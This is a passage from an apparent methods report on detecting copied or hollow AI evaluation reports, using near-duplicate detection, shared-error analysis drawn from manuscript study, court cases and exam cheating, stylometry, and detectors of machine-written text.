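| SimHash | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| Shingling, then SimHash as a filter | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.99 |

Both methods did badly on pages from the same site, and Henzinger attributed most of the errors to boilerplate. One such site was a database about the history of Herefordshire, whose pages had 1,000 to 2,000 words and differed in about 20 consecutive words. SimHash performed worst on a British business directory, whose pages shared about 1,000 words and differed in one to five, such as a telephone number.

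METR's two reviews showed that one evaluator's reports can resemble the pages of one website. Precision on pairs of pages from the same site is therefore the better guide to what to expect if a regulator compared one evaluator's reports with each other. With shingling alone, about two in three flags would be mistaken or unclear.

A regulator comparing reports by different evaluators shouldn't expect the precision of 0.86 or 0.90 found for pages on different sites. Many of those page pairs were easy cases with no equivalent among such reports. Of the 152 cross-site pairs in the shingling sample, 108 differed only in the web address, often because they were identical advertisements for unused domain names. Without those pairs, precision would be a little over half for shingling, and the same calculation gives about a third for SimHash.

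Manku and colleagues tested SimHash on 8 billion web pages using 64-bit fingerprints. They sampled an equal number of pairs at each difference from one to ten bits and judged them by hand using Henzinger's guidelines. When they counted pairs that differed by up to three bits as near-duplicates, precision and recall (the share of real near-duplicates that a method finds) were both near 0.75. True recall may be lower, because their figure leaves out any near-duplicates whose fingerprints differed by more than ten bits. They also found clusters of matching fingerprints from empty pages, error messages and the login pages of websites that used the same forum software.

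Precision is still low in newer studies. In *LessLeak-Bench*, Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues (2025) searched a language model's training data for copies of 83 software-engineering tests, using MinHash with two-word shingles and a Jaccard threshold of 0.7. Two people independently labelled each flagged pair, and a third settled the few disagreements. Of the 6,691 flagged pairs, 1,950 were real duplicates, a precision of 29%.

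Precision also varied widely between collections at the same threshold. In QuixBugs, a set of small programs, all 84 flagged pairs were real matches. In SWE-Bench, which includes reports of software faults, only 221 of 2,175 flagged pairs were real matches, or about 10%. A regulator who used a threshold from another kind of document could therefore get very high or very low precision.

*Epstein Files Engine* (Nguyen, Freedman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test closer to an investigator's work, in which the New York Times searched for repeated pages in the US Justice Department's files on the financier Jeffrey Epstein. The team's program combined an embedding of each page's text with a fingerprint of its image. They matched each of about 2.7 million pages with its nearest neighbour, and one person labelled a sample of 400 pairs. The last column below is calculated from the paper's figures,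 on the assumption that the proportions would be the same if the 18% of pairs left unclassified were included.

| Threshold | Precision | Recall | Implied share of distinct pairs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.26 | about 1% |
| 0.92 (the one in use) | 0.28 | 0.86 | about 18% |
| 0.80 | 0.08 | 1.00 | nearly all |

At the strictest threshold, the program wrongly flagged about 1% of distinct pairs and missed three-quarters of the duplicates. Yet more than a third of its flags were wrong, because only about 8% of all the pairs were duplicates. The journalists chose the middle threshold because they preferred false alarms to missed duplicates. They also found some false alarms useful, such as the same form completed on different dates, which let them trace what had changed.

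Their thresholds use a different scale from Jaccard similarity. The program averages the text score, the image score and a constant of 1, so two pages with nothing in common still score 0.33. A score of 0.92 means the text and image scores average 0.88. Investigators can't apply one method's threshold to another, even if both methods' scores run from 0 to 1.

The studies also disagree about what counts as a duplicate. Nguyen and colleagues labelled two records on the same form as distinct. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of scanned documents, counted two completed copies of one form as duplicates and called them a "template match". This was reasonable because programs tested on that collection had to recognise a document's type, which depends largely on its layout.

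An investigator looking for hollow evaluations needs to find template matches, even though many will be innocent. Henzinger would have counted a match between two reports that differ only in the model's name and scores as an error, so some of the "errors" in these tests are pairs an investigator would want to read. None of the studies checked whether the work described in a document had taken place, so their precision figures apply to finding copies, not to finding hollow reports.

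### A baseline from scientific papers

Citron and Ginsparg measured how much text honest authors normally reuse, which a regulator would also need to know. They compared about 757,000 papers from 1991 to 2012 on arXiv, an online archive of scientific work. Before comparing the papers, they removed the reference lists and, where possible, quotations. They also excluded papers from very large experimental teams, whose long author lists and standard text looked like copying.

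To save memory, they kept only some of the seven-word sequences, using a method that still finds every shared run of at least 12 words. They then deleted any sequence that appeared in papers by four or more unconnected groups of authors, assuming it was a common phrase. This removed only about 4% of the remaining sequences.

Authors reused their own text roughly 100 times as often as they reused other people's without citing it. Citron and Ginsparg therefore set separate thresholds of 100 shared sequences (about 35 sentences) for papers with an author in common and 20 (about 7 sentences) for papers without. About 7% of reviews, theses and conference papers shared at least half their text with other papers, compared with under 0.6% of the rest.

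From June 2011, arXiv put a public notice on new papers whose text overlap was well above the normal level for their type. It flagged about 250 a month, or just over 3% of submissions. Rewording lowers the measured overlap, and some authors got rid of their notices by revising the text repeatedly.

Citron and Ginsparg considered their flags reliable but did not publish a measured error rate. They described several kinds of false positive. Two authors may quote the same earlier paper, and if it isn't in the collection, one appears to have copied the other. An author may reuse a passage from a paper written with a former colleague and appear to be copying that colleague's later work. A chart pasted from another PDF can bring along hidden text that neither the author nor the reader sees. Evaluators who once worked together, or who paste in the same developer's chart, could cause the same false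 positives.

### Lowering the number of false positives

Scoring each section separately helps reduce both missed copies and false alarms. Suppose two reports of 1,000 shingles have nothing in common except an identical 60-shingle explanation of why the model is safe. The Jaccard similarity (J) of the whole reports is 60 / 1,940 = 0.03, which is too low to draw attention. If that explanation is a section of its own, its score is 1. Separate scores also stop a long, identical method description from making two reports with different findings look like copies.

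A text comparison needs to exclude sections below a minimum length or check them differently, because two reports could easily share a sentence such as "No safety concerns were identified" by chance. In *CMASS*, almost 20% of the shortest documents had an exact duplicate in the collection.

Investigators can also give common phrases less weight, without deciding by hand which passages are boilerplate. A standard formula gives each shingle a weight of ln(N / d), where N is the number of reports in the collection and d is the number that contain the shingle. In a collection of 200 reports, a shingle that occurs in 180 has a weight of 0.11, and one that occurs in two has a weight of 4.6.

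The weighted score is the total weight of the shared shingles divided by the total weight of all distinct shingles. In the worked example, suppose the 850 required shingles occur in 180 reports, the other 50 shared shingles occur only in these two reports, and each of the 200 unshared shingles occurs in one report. The shared weight is about 90 + 230 = 320 and the total weight is about 1,380, so the score is 0.23. Removing the required wording by hand gave a similar score of 0.20.

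This approach works poorly when one evaluator has issued many hollow reports. If 150 of them contain the same invented reasoning, a program that counts reports will treat that reasoning as a common phrase and almost ignore it. Citron and Ginsparg avoided a similar problem by counting unconnected groups of authors, so any number of papers by one group counted only once. A program that compares evaluation reports could count unconnected evaluators instead of reports.

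An investigator should choose the threshold using the reference set of sound reports. Suppose the set contains 100 reports and the investigator records the highest score each one gets against any of the others. If three of these scores are above a proposed threshold, the estimated false-positive rate is 3%. With so few reports, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6% to 8.5%.

An investigator who tries many thresholds and keeps the best one will also overestimate the method's accuracy. To avoid this, Henzinger split the shingling sample in two, chose the SimHash cut-off on one half and measured precision on the other. The cut-off gave a precision of 0.79 and kept 79% of the correct pairs that shingling had found. Raising shingling's own agreement threshold instead gave a precision of only 0.56 and found fewer correct pairs.

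The false-positive rate also rises as the collection grows, because each report has more chances to match another. Suppose a sound report has a 0.1% chance of exceeding the threshold when compared with any one other report, and that these chances are independent. Against 100 reports, the chance of at least one false match is about 10%, and against 500 it is about 39%. A threshold chosen on a small reference set therefore needs to be raised for a large archive.

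Reports by the same evaluator need a higher threshold than reports by different evaluators, for reasons that Henzinger's same-site results and the arXiv study both suggest. Ideally, each evaluator would have its own threshold, based on its earlier reports of the same type. Few AI evaluators have published enough reports for that, so an investigator would often have to read the matching passages in order of score, highest first, instead of relying on a fixed threshold.

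## Shared errors as evidence of a common source

The mistakes in matching passages deserve the closest reading. Two evaluators who work independently will usually both spell a model's name correctly. They are far less likely to misspell it in the same way, so a shared misspelling is much stronger evidence of a common source than a shared correct spelling.

### Manuscripts and directories

Editors of ancient and medieval texts have treated shared errors as evidence of a common source since the nineteenth century. The author's original is usually lost, so the editor has to work out from the surviving handwritten copies which scribe copied which manuscript. The method is named after the German scholar Karl Lachmann. According to the University of Zurich's *Lachmann's method*, Gaston Paris firmly established the use of common errors in the 1870s, and Paul Maas wrote the first manual in 1927.

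The University of Helsinki's *Common errors method* explains that shared correct wording doesn't show that two copies are closely related, because both could have inherited it from the original. A shared mistake must have entered later. The university's *Error, conjunctive* gives an example from three manuscripts of a commentary by Thomas Aquinas. One has "omnia" (all things), which the context requires, while the other two have "divina" (divine things). Those two probably descend from a lost copy that already contained the mistake.

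The most useful mistakes are hard for scribes to make independently and hard for later scribes to correct. Maas also used mistakes to rule out copying. The University of Antwerp's *error (separative)* reproduces a definition in which a manuscript is independent of another if it lacks one of the other's mistakes that no scribe of the period could have corrected by guesswork. Suppose two evaluation reports share three odd misspellings, but the later one has a page of results that the earlier one lacks. The later author must have got that page elsewhere, perhaps from real tests.

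This reasoning fails when a scribe combined several manuscripts, and Maas saw no remedy for that. The same problem arises when an evaluator works from an old report, a developer's briefing and a published protocol.

Courts have used shared mistakes as evidence of copying. In *List Pub. Co. v. Keller* (1887), the Circuit Court for the Southern District of New York compared two directories of fashionable New Yorkers. More than 2,800 of the roughly 3,500 New York names in the *Social Register* were also in its older rival, *The List*. The judge called that overlap "quite inconclusive" by itself, since both publishers were choosing from the same small social world. But the *Social Register* also repeated 39 of *The List*'s errors, including entries for dead people and for people who had never existed. Its publisher claimed to have worked from private visiting lists but did not produce them. The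 judge granted a preliminary injunction but left open whether better evidence at the final hearing would explain the errors.

The order of publication matters too. In *Frank Shepard Co. v. Zachary P. Taylor Pub. Co.* (1912), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit considered two rival guides to legal citations that shared 138 errors in about 50 pages. Thirteen were citations that had never existed. The judges asked which publisher had made the mistakes first, and the Shepard company identified 29 that had appeared first in its own guide. The defendant suggested that both publishers might have copied an earlier work but offered no proof. The judges inferred that the defendant had also copied correct citations, though nobody could determine how many.

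Authors can also copy their own earlier work. In *George T. Bisel Co. v. Welsh*, one man had compiled legal digests five and six years apart that contained the same errors. The court thought even the same author would be unlikely to repeat those mistakes if he had done the work afresh. An evaluator who reuses an old report could leave the same kind of evidence.

Balganesh and Menell (2022) explain in *Proving Copying* that courts usually infer copying from similarity together with "access", meaning the accused author had a chance to see the earlier work. An investigator should likewise check whether an evaluator could have seen the other report, particularly if that report was confidential.

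Some publishers deliberately plant fictitious names in their directories so that a rival who copies the directory will copy those too, as *proof of copying* describes. A developer could similarly put a harmless invented detail in each evaluator's confidential briefing, but a match would only show that text came from the briefing.

### What one shared mistake is worth

The likelihood ratio introduced earlier measures the strength of this evidence. Suppose that a report contains a mistake found in 1 of every 1,000 independently written reports, and that authors who copy text carry the mistake over half the time. These numbers are invented. If a second report contains the mistake, the likelihood ratio in favour of a common source is:

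0.5 / 0.001 = 500

A correct sentence that appears in 80% of independent reports and 95% of copied ones has a likelihood ratio of only 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.2.

*Similarities as Evidence for Common Ancestry* (Sober and Steel, 2015) derives a ratio of the same form for species that share a trait. The ratio is the chance that one species has the trait if a related species has it, divided by how common the trait is overall. Darwin noticed that useful traits can be poor evidence of ancestry. For example, whales and fish have similar bodies because both swim. In one of the paper's models, harmful traits are the best evidence of common ancestry, followed by neutral traits and then useful ones. Mistakes in reports resemble harmful traits because authors try to remove them.

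A shared feature can be strong evidence of a common source even when it is useful. The genetic code serves the same purpose in every organism and is still strong evidence of common ancestry, presumably because many other codes would have worked. Similarly, a correct but arbitrary choice, such as an unusual order for the results, could be as informative as a mistake if independent authors rarely made it.

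The ratio shrinks with each further copy. If three authors copy the text in succession and each keeps the mistake half the time, the mistake survives with probability 0.5³ = 0.125, and the ratio falls from 500 to 125.

A ratio of 500 multiplies the odds of a common source by 500, so the result depends on the odds before anyone found the mistake. If those were 1 to 1,000, the new odds are 500 to 1,000, a probability of about 33%. A common source is then half as likely as independent writing, not 500 times as likely.

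Prior odds can easily be that low when a program searches every pair in a large collection. In a collection of 500 independent reports, each of the 124,750 pairs has a one-in-a-million chance of sharing a particular mistake this rare. If there are 100 such mistakes that authors could make, about 12 pairs will share one by coincidence. An investigator who already suspected two reports before finding a match therefore has stronger grounds for suspicion than one who searched the whole collection for any match.

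The figure of 1 in 1,000 is also hard to establish. If a reference set of 100 sound reports contains no example of the mistake, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%, which would give a ratio of only 0.5 / 0.03, or about 17. Too few AI evaluation reports exist to measure the frequency of rare mistakes directly, so an investigator would often have to estimate it by considering how many different mistakes an author could have made.

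### When several mistakes can be multiplied

The investigator can multiply the ratios for two mistakes if the mistakes arise independently and authors who copy text keep or correct each one independently. Two mistakes like the one above give a combined ratio of 500 × 500 = 250,000.

Multiplying the ratios for two mistakes as if they were independent gives the wrong result when one mistake leads to the other. Suppose two evaluators both misread 120 tasks as 210, and both then report the wrong success rate. Anyone who made the first mistake would probably make the second, so the correct calculation multiplies the first ratio by the ratio for the second mistake *given the first*. If the first ratio is 500, and the wrong rate follows in 95% of copied reports and 80% of independent ones, the combined ratio is 500 × 0.95 / 0.80, or about 594.

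Mistakes that only one report contains count too. Suppose the first report has ten rare mistakes and the second repeats two of them. Under the same assumptions, each missing mistake has a ratio of about 0.5, because authors who copied would have removed it half the time and independent authors would almost never have made it. Eight missing mistakes reduce 250,000 to about 980. This is still strong evidence, but someone who reported only the matches would have exaggerated it by a factor of more than 250. (If the second author copied just one section, the comparison should cover only the mistakes in that section.)

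A small tendency for evaluators to make the same mistakes has a surprisingly large effect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out the standard formula for the chance that two sources make the same error:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two sources' error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent. With error rates of 10% and 5%, independent sources are both wrong 0.5% of the time, but this rises to 5% if the more accurate source is wrong only when the other is too.

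For the invented mistake with a rate of 1 in 1,000, a correlation of 0.01 between the two evaluators' errors raises the chance that the second report contains it by coincidence from 0.1% to about 1.1%. The likelihood ratio falls from 500 to about 45. An investigator therefore needs to know what the evaluators had in common, such as software, training or source material, before multiplying any likelihood ratios.

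### Copied answers in examinations

Pupils who copy from a neighbour copy wrong answers too, so examiners have well-tested methods for detecting copying. *A derivation of the optimal answer-copying index and some applications* (Romero, Riascos and Jara, 2014) compares eight versions of two statistical tests on 12 national examinations that Colombian pupils took in 2009.

For each question, the tests first estimate the chance that two pupils would give the same answer without copying, based on the pupils' ability and how often others chose each option. An able pupil is likely to match a correct answer and unlikely to match an unpopular wrong one. The sum of these chances is the expected number of matches, and the tests flag pairs with many more. For example, if an exam has 50 questions and a 40% chance of a match on each, the expected number is 20 and the standard deviation is √(50 × 0.4 ×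 0.6), or about 3.5. A test that allows one false alarm per 1,000 honest pairs would then flag pairs with about 31 or more matches.

Romero and colleagues measured the false-positive rates of tests for copying on 100,000 pairs of pupils from different examination rooms, who couldn't have copied from each other. They had set every test to flag 1 honest pair in 1,000, but the actual rates ranged from 0.23 to 2.59 per 1,000, depending on the test and the examination. They discarded three versions that consistently flagged too many pairs. Of the rest, they preferred the one that caught the most simulated copying. Its false-positive rate was between 0.52 and 1.07 per 1,000.

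Such accuracy depends on having a lot of data. Between about 45,000 and 405,000 pupils took each examination, and all answered the same questions. Evaluators write far fewer reports and choose much of the content themselves, so any estimate of the chance of an innocent match would be much less accurate.

False alarms accumulate in tests for exam copying, as they do in a large archive of reports. A room of 30 pupils needs 870 comparisons because the test checks whether each pupil copied from each of the others. Romero and colleagues therefore tightened the threshold when they looked for rooms with widespread copying. *Investigating the existence of social networks in cheating behaviors in medical students* also corrected for the number of comparisons in its analysis of 7,403 examinations at the University of Porto.

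The Colombian testing agency uses these statistics to decide which rooms to retest, not to accuse individuals. If the test flags more than 60% of the pupils in a room, they all have to sit the examination again under stricter supervision. For an AI evaluation, the equivalent would be to repeat a sample of the tests.

Measuring how many cheats a method misses is harder, because investigators seldom know who cheated. Romero and colleagues avoided this problem by altering honest pupils' answers to match someone else's. *The Detection of Cheating on E-Exams in Higher Education* describes an experiment in which researchers induced cheating, so they had realistic data and knew who the cheats were. Someone could test shared-error analysis the same way by commissioning a few evaluation reports from writers told to copy.

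### Misprints in scientific citations

Shared mistakes can also show how common copying is across a body of work. Simkin and Roychowdhury (2011), in *Theory of citing*, studied misprints in citations to 12 well-known scientific papers. One of the papers had 4,301 citations, and 196 of them contained a misprint in the volume, page number or year. There were only 45 distinct misprints, and one wrong page number appeared 78 times.

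The simplest estimate assumes that the 45 authors who each introduced a new misprint had consulted the original paper, and that the other 151 had copied someone else's citation. This puts the share who consulted the original at 45/196, or about 23%. Copying a correct citation leaves no trace, but authors presumably copy correct and misprinted citations equally often, so the estimate should apply to both. Simkin and Roychowdhury simulated how misprints spread and estimated that the share for all 12 papers was 18%, and very probably below 34%. They concluded that authors copy 70–90% of scientific citations from other papers' reference lists.

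Simkin and Roychowdhury's earlier paper, *Read before you cite!*, underestimated the role of coincidence. It put the chance of accidentally repeating a one-digit misprint in a four-digit page number at 1 in 10,000, but only 36 numbers differ from a given four-digit number in exactly one digit. Their later paper answered this objection by assuming that a misprint had a 1 in 50 chance of being the popular one. Coincidence would then account for about 4 of the 196 misprints, far fewer than the 78 observed.

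Other corrections matter more, such as allowing for authors who repeated their own misprints or a co-author's, which raised the simple estimate from 23% to 29%. When Simkin and Roychowdhury checked 88 misprints against the original articles, they found that the citation database had introduced 16 of them. An investigator who finds the same mistake in two reports should similarly check the original files, in case a program that extracted the text introduced it.

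A shared error is stronger evidence that a scientist copied a citation than that they didn't read the paper. Simkin and Roychowdhury counted someone as a reader only if that person had taken the citation from the original or another trusted source. A scientist could read a paper carefully and still copy its page numbers from a colleague's list. They acknowledged that they couldn't rigorously exclude this, but thought it rare. Similarly, an evaluator could run every test but reuse an old description of them.

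### How honest authors come to share a mistake

Templates can spread mistakes to people who have never seen each other's work. In *The mystery of the phantom reference*, Harzing (2017) investigated a paper called "The art of writing a scientific article", which had almost 400 citations but did not exist. Elsevier had invented it to show authors how to format a reference. According to Retraction Watch's *The "phantom reference"* (2017), nearly 90% of the citations were in conference papers, and Harzing suspected that some authors had left the example in by mistake or hadn't realised they should replace it. The error is strong evidence that an author used the template, but it doesn't indicate whether they did the research.

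Evaluators who trust a developer's briefing may all repeat its errors, such as a wrong date for the model's training data. Shared software can also cause identical errors, since a faulty formula in a common scoring program will give everyone who uses it the same wrong percentage.

Language models are another cause of shared errors, because different models often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found substantial agreement on wrong answers, especially between accurate models and between models from the same company. Reports that evaluators draft with different products may therefore still contain the same mistakes.

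Gorbett and colleagues found that when pairs of models judged the same claims, their errors had a correlation of about 0.25. With that correlation, the likelihood ratio for the invented mistake above would fall from 500 to about 2. Rare slips in a long report may be correlated differently from errors in true-or-false judgements, so this only illustrates how much evidence a shared drafting tool could remove.

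The files an evaluator gives to such a tool can also cause errors. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, 60% of the incorrect information came from cases where the generated card did not accurately reflect its cited sources, and the source files sometimes disagreed. Two evaluators who gave the same inconsistent files to similar tools could easily publish the same wrong figure.

A shared mistake can be hard to trace. One example is the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", which sounds like a laboratory technique but is nonsense. Retraction Watch (2025) reports that a Russian chemist noticed it in a published paper and commented on it in 2022. Scientific fraud investigators treat such odd phrases as "fingerprints" of paper mills, businesses that sell fake research papers.

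*A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) reports that "vegetative electron microscopy" appears in 22 papers and identifies several possible sources. Software that digitised two papers from the 1950s had joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. The Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" also differ by a single dot, and scanning electron microscopy is a common technique. A translation error therefore probably explains two papers from 2017 and 2019 that use the phrase in their English captions and abstracts.

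Language models then learned the nonsense phrase. When Snoswell and colleagues gave several models snippets of the original papers to complete, GPT-3 consistently produced it, while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. The newer GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still repeated the error.

Two authors could therefore have used the phrase because one copied the other, both mistranslated the same Farsi term, or both used a language model. The likelihood ratio for copying depends on the authors being compared. It would be very high for two people who wrote in English before 2020 without software, and much lower for two who wrote in Farsi or used the same model.

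The phrase also doesn't prove that the experiments were fake. Some of the papers had other serious problems, and Springer Nature retracted one after an investigation that also found signs of compromised peer review. But the publisher MDPI corrected an article to read "scanning electron microscopy", which is what an honest author with a bad translation would have meant. Elsevier defended the phrase in one of its papers, then issued a correction.

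### Mistakes to look for in AI evaluations

Four kinds of mistake would be particularly useful in AI evaluation reports. All the examples in the table are invented.

| Mistake | Invented example | Innocent cause to check |
|---|---|---|
| Another model's name left in | A report on Model B concludes that Model A is safe to release | The evaluator updated its own earlier report and missed one name |
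| Wrong version number | Two reports on version 4.2 both say that the evaluators tested version 4.1 | The developer's briefing gave the wrong version |
| Impossible sample size | Two reports give a success rate of 33% on 20 tasks, although 20 single attempts allow only multiples of 5% | The evaluators ran each task several times and left this out |
| Repeated arithmetic slip | Two reports convert 17 successes out of 40 into 45% instead of 42.5% | Both evaluators used the same faulty spreadsheet |

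If a report names a model other than the one it evaluates, this can suggest that text was copied, even before an investigator finds a second report. Oil-spill plans for the Gulf of Mexico contained a similar error when they mentioned walruses, which do not live there. The name also suggests which earlier report to look for. Before treating the name as evidence of copying, an investigator should rule out a deliberate comparison between the two models.

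The location of a mistake affects what an investigator can infer from it. A wrong version number in a method section suggests that the author reused that section, but the author may well have still run the tests. Even a likelihood ratio of 250,000 for a common source couldn't raise the odds that the report is hollow by more than the factor of 1.5 in the earlier example.

A shared mistake in the results is more serious, because each author should have had new results to report. If two reports on unrelated models both give 17 successes out of 40 and both wrongly convert it to 45%, a faulty spreadsheet could explain the conversion but not the matching counts. One matching count could be a coincidence, but if the same counts and errors appeared throughout a table, the investigator would have good reason to ask for the logs of both sets of tests.

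## Writing style and machine-written text: what controlled tests show

The same writer can produce two reports that share no sentences or mistakes. Stylometry is the attempt to identify a writer from their habits, such as how often they use "which" or a semicolon. If it worked well on AI evaluation reports, it could reveal that one person wrote the reports of supposedly independent evaluators, or that a developer drafted an evaluator's conclusions. Language models make this harder, because people who draft with the same model may end up with the same style.

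### Turning style into numbers

Most stylometry programs count words that carry little meaning, such as "the", "of" and "which". *Detecting Authorship in Political Texts with Inductive Stylometry* (2026) explains that stylometry focuses on these words, which researchers who study the subject of a text usually discard. Writers use them without much thought, and they occur often enough to count. Many programs also count short sequences of characters. The word "tests", for example, contains the three-character sequences "tes", "est" and "sts". These counts reflect spelling, word endings and, if the program keeps it, punctuation.

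John Burrows devised the standard measure, Burrows's Delta, in 2002. An investigator calculates it in three steps:

1. Choose the most frequent words in a collection of texts, and calculate how often each one occurs per 1,000 words in every text. According to *Is Luke the Author of a Gospel and the Acts* (2026), researchers commonly use between 50 and 500 words.
2. Convert each rate to a z-score, which is the rate minus the collection's average for that word, divided by the standard deviation.
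3. For each candidate author, find the difference between the candidate's z-score and the disputed text's z-score for every word. Ignore minus signs and average the differences.

For m words, a disputed text D and a candidate A, the formula is:

Δ = (1/m) × Σ |z(D) − z(A)|

The candidate with the lowest Delta is the most likely author. In the invented example below, an investigator compares a disputed report with earlier reports by two evaluators, using only three words. The z-scores are in brackets.

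| Word | Average rate (standard deviation) | Disputed report | Evaluator A | Evaluator B | Difference for A | Difference for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 60 (5) | 65 (1.0) | 63 (0.6) | 58 (−0.4) | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| of | 30 (4) | 26 (−1.0) | 28 (−0.5) | 34 (1.0) | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| which | 4 (1) | 5.5 (1.5) | 5 (1.0) | 3.5 (−0.5) | 0.5 | 2.0 |

Delta is 1.4 / 3 = 0.47 for evaluator A and 5.4 / 3 = 1.8 for evaluator B, so A is the closer match. Using z-scores keeps "the" from dominating the result just because it is common.

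Delta only ranks the candidates that the investigator supplies. *Is Luke the Author of a Gospel and the Acts* includes a formula that turns the distances into probabilities that add up to 1. With the formula's constant set to 1, evaluator A would get 79% and evaluator B 21%, even if a third organisation had written the report.

Copied passages also distort Delta. In the same study, a passage shared by two texts clearly affected the score, so an investigator should delete matching passages first, or Delta will partly measure copying again. Subject matter can distort the score too. *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026) dropped pronouns and any word that appeared in too few of the texts. For AI evaluations, it would make sense to drop words like "model" and "task" as well. *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics* (Pronin and Kazartsev, 2026) breaks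 each distance down by word, which would show an investigator whether a match depended on only one or two words.

### Testing whether two texts have the same author

An investigator often has only two texts and a suspicion that one person wrote both, with no list of candidate authors. Checking whether two texts share an author is called authorship verification. PAN, a long-running series of competitions, has tested methods for this several times by running teams' software on the same texts.

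Results have depended heavily on the kind of text. *Authorship Verification* (2016) describes a system that entered the 2015 competition. One measure was how often a system ranked a case with one author above a case with two, so guessing would give 0.5. On this measure the system scored 0.76 in Dutch, the third-best result, but only 0.60 in English. Its developers thought one reason was that the English texts more often differed in topic and genre.

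Later competitions used fan fiction, and programs did fairly well even when the two stories came from different fictional worlds. Such tests assume that texts with different topic labels cover different subjects. *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification* (2024) questions this assumption. If two labels cover similar subjects, a program can score well by recognising the subject.

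*Overview of the Authorship Verification Task at PAN 2023* (Stamatatos, Kredens and colleagues, 2023) describes a harder test. About 100 native English speakers aged 18 to 22 supplied essays, emails, interviews and transcribed speech. The test set had 9,656 pairs of texts by 56 of these people. Each pair combined two types of text, such as an essay and an email, and in half the pairs one person had written both texts. Eleven teams took part, and the organisers called the effectiveness of every method "quite low". A simple program that compared four-character sequences was very competitive with the neural networks.

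Two evaluation reports are more alike in form than an essay and an interview, so verification should work better on them than it did in 2023. But AI evaluation reports all cover similar subjects, and Stamatatos and colleagues warn that a shared topic can make texts by different people look like the work of one author. An investigator can't tell from PAN's results how often this would happen with evaluation reports, and would have to measure it on reports whose authors are known.

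### Short passages, teams and house style

The conclusions of an evaluation may fill only a page, which is very little text for stylometry. In the example above, "which" occurs 4 times per 1,000 words on average, with a standard deviation of 1 between texts. In a 500-word conclusion, the expected count is 2. If each use is independent, the count will typically vary by about √2 = 1.4 through chance alone, or 2.8 per 1,000 words, which is nearly three times the standard deviation between texts. In a 10,000-word report, chance variation falls to about 0.6 per 1,000 words. For its 2023 test, PAN joined short emails until each sample had at least 2,000 characters.

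The newest language models can often name an author from a single text, but they also do worse when the text is short. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested several models without giving them web access or samples of anyone's writing. The best, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, named the author of 14% of the stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000 words, though each group had only about 30 stories.

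The same model named the reviewer of 55% of 15,136 unpublished reviews from ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Giving it the public list of 3,672 reviewers raised its accuracy on a sample of 2,000 reviews from 55% to 76%. An investigator could supply a much shorter list, because few people evaluate AI models for a living. However, the model could name only people whose writing it had probably seen during training. It named none of the reviewers it had rated as completely unfamiliar.

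Part of this ability comes from recognising the subject. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the full text of 34 recent papers, and it named one of the authors for 76% of them. When they gave it only each paper's title and abstract and asked for two researchers who worked on the problem, it named an author of the paper in 53% of cases. A model might similarly attribute a report on strategic deception to Apollo Research from its subject alone.

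Evaluation reports usually have several authors. In PAN's *Multi-Author Writing Style Analysis 2026* (2026), teams had to find the sentences where a document's author changes. An edited report may have no such points, because several people may have worked on the same sentence. Editors also standardise punctuation, spelling and contractions, which stylometry partly relies on. As a result, colleagues may be mistaken for a single writer, and someone who moves to another evaluator may not be recognised as the same person.

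### One writer behind several evaluators

Suppose a regulator compares 1,000 pairs of reports from different evaluators, and five of the pairs share a writer. The regulator's program flags 90% of the pairs that share a writer and 5% of the pairs that don't. On average, it will flag 4.5 pairs correctly and about 50 wrongly, so only about 8% of the flagged pairs will share a writer. These invented error rates are optimistic. A program that achieved them would score at least 0.855 on the measure described earlier, while the 2015 system scored 0.60 in English.

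A frontier model's confident answers may be more useful. When Claude Fable 5.2 named an author of a recently published text with at least 25% confidence, it was right 87% of the time. If it confidently named the same person as the author of reports from two evaluators, a regulator would have reason to ask who wrote them.

Two evaluators' reports may share a writer for innocent reasons. Both evaluators may have hired the same freelance editor, or an author may have changed jobs. A shared writer also doesn't mean that tests are missing, since one technical writer can describe real work by two separate teams. The finding would matter most if the evaluators had claimed that their teams had no contact.

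### A developer behind an evaluator's conclusions

Stylometry is better suited to checking whether a developer drafted an evaluator's conclusions. The two obvious candidate authors are the evaluator and the developer, so an investigator can compare the conclusions with the evaluator's earlier reports and the developer's system cards. Both sets of documents cover much the same subject, so differences in topic are less likely to distort the comparison. If the developer wrote the conclusions, the evaluation was not independent, even if every test took place.

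Passage length is still a serious problem. System cards also have many authors, so the developer may not have one recognisable style. Developers can influence a report's wording legitimately, too. For example, OpenAI reviews its assessors' publications for factual accuracy, and its corrections could bring some of its phrasing into a sound report.

An investigator can measure the false-positive rate by running the same comparison on conclusions that evaluators are known to have written themselves. A rate of 10% would be far too high to support an accusation, but a match could still justify asking for the drafts. The drafts' dates and tracked changes would be much better evidence of who wrote the conclusions.

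### How accurate are detectors of machine-written text?

Detectors only have to decide whether a language model produced a text, not identify its author. Liang and colleagues reported in 2023 that early detectors often mistook essays by non-native English writers for machine-written text.

The best commercial detectors are now much more accurate. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), Saha, Juneja and colleagues tested five detectors on 50,156 peer reviews. They started with 3,499 reviews from 2017 or earlier, before reviewers could have used a modern language model. They then had models write new reviews of the same papers, expand a reviewer's main points, or polish a human review without changing its content. The table gives the share of each type that the two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, labelled as AI-generated.

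| Type of review | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Written entirely by a model | 98.3% | 95.8% |
| Expanded by a model from a person's main points | 92.6% | 89.4% |
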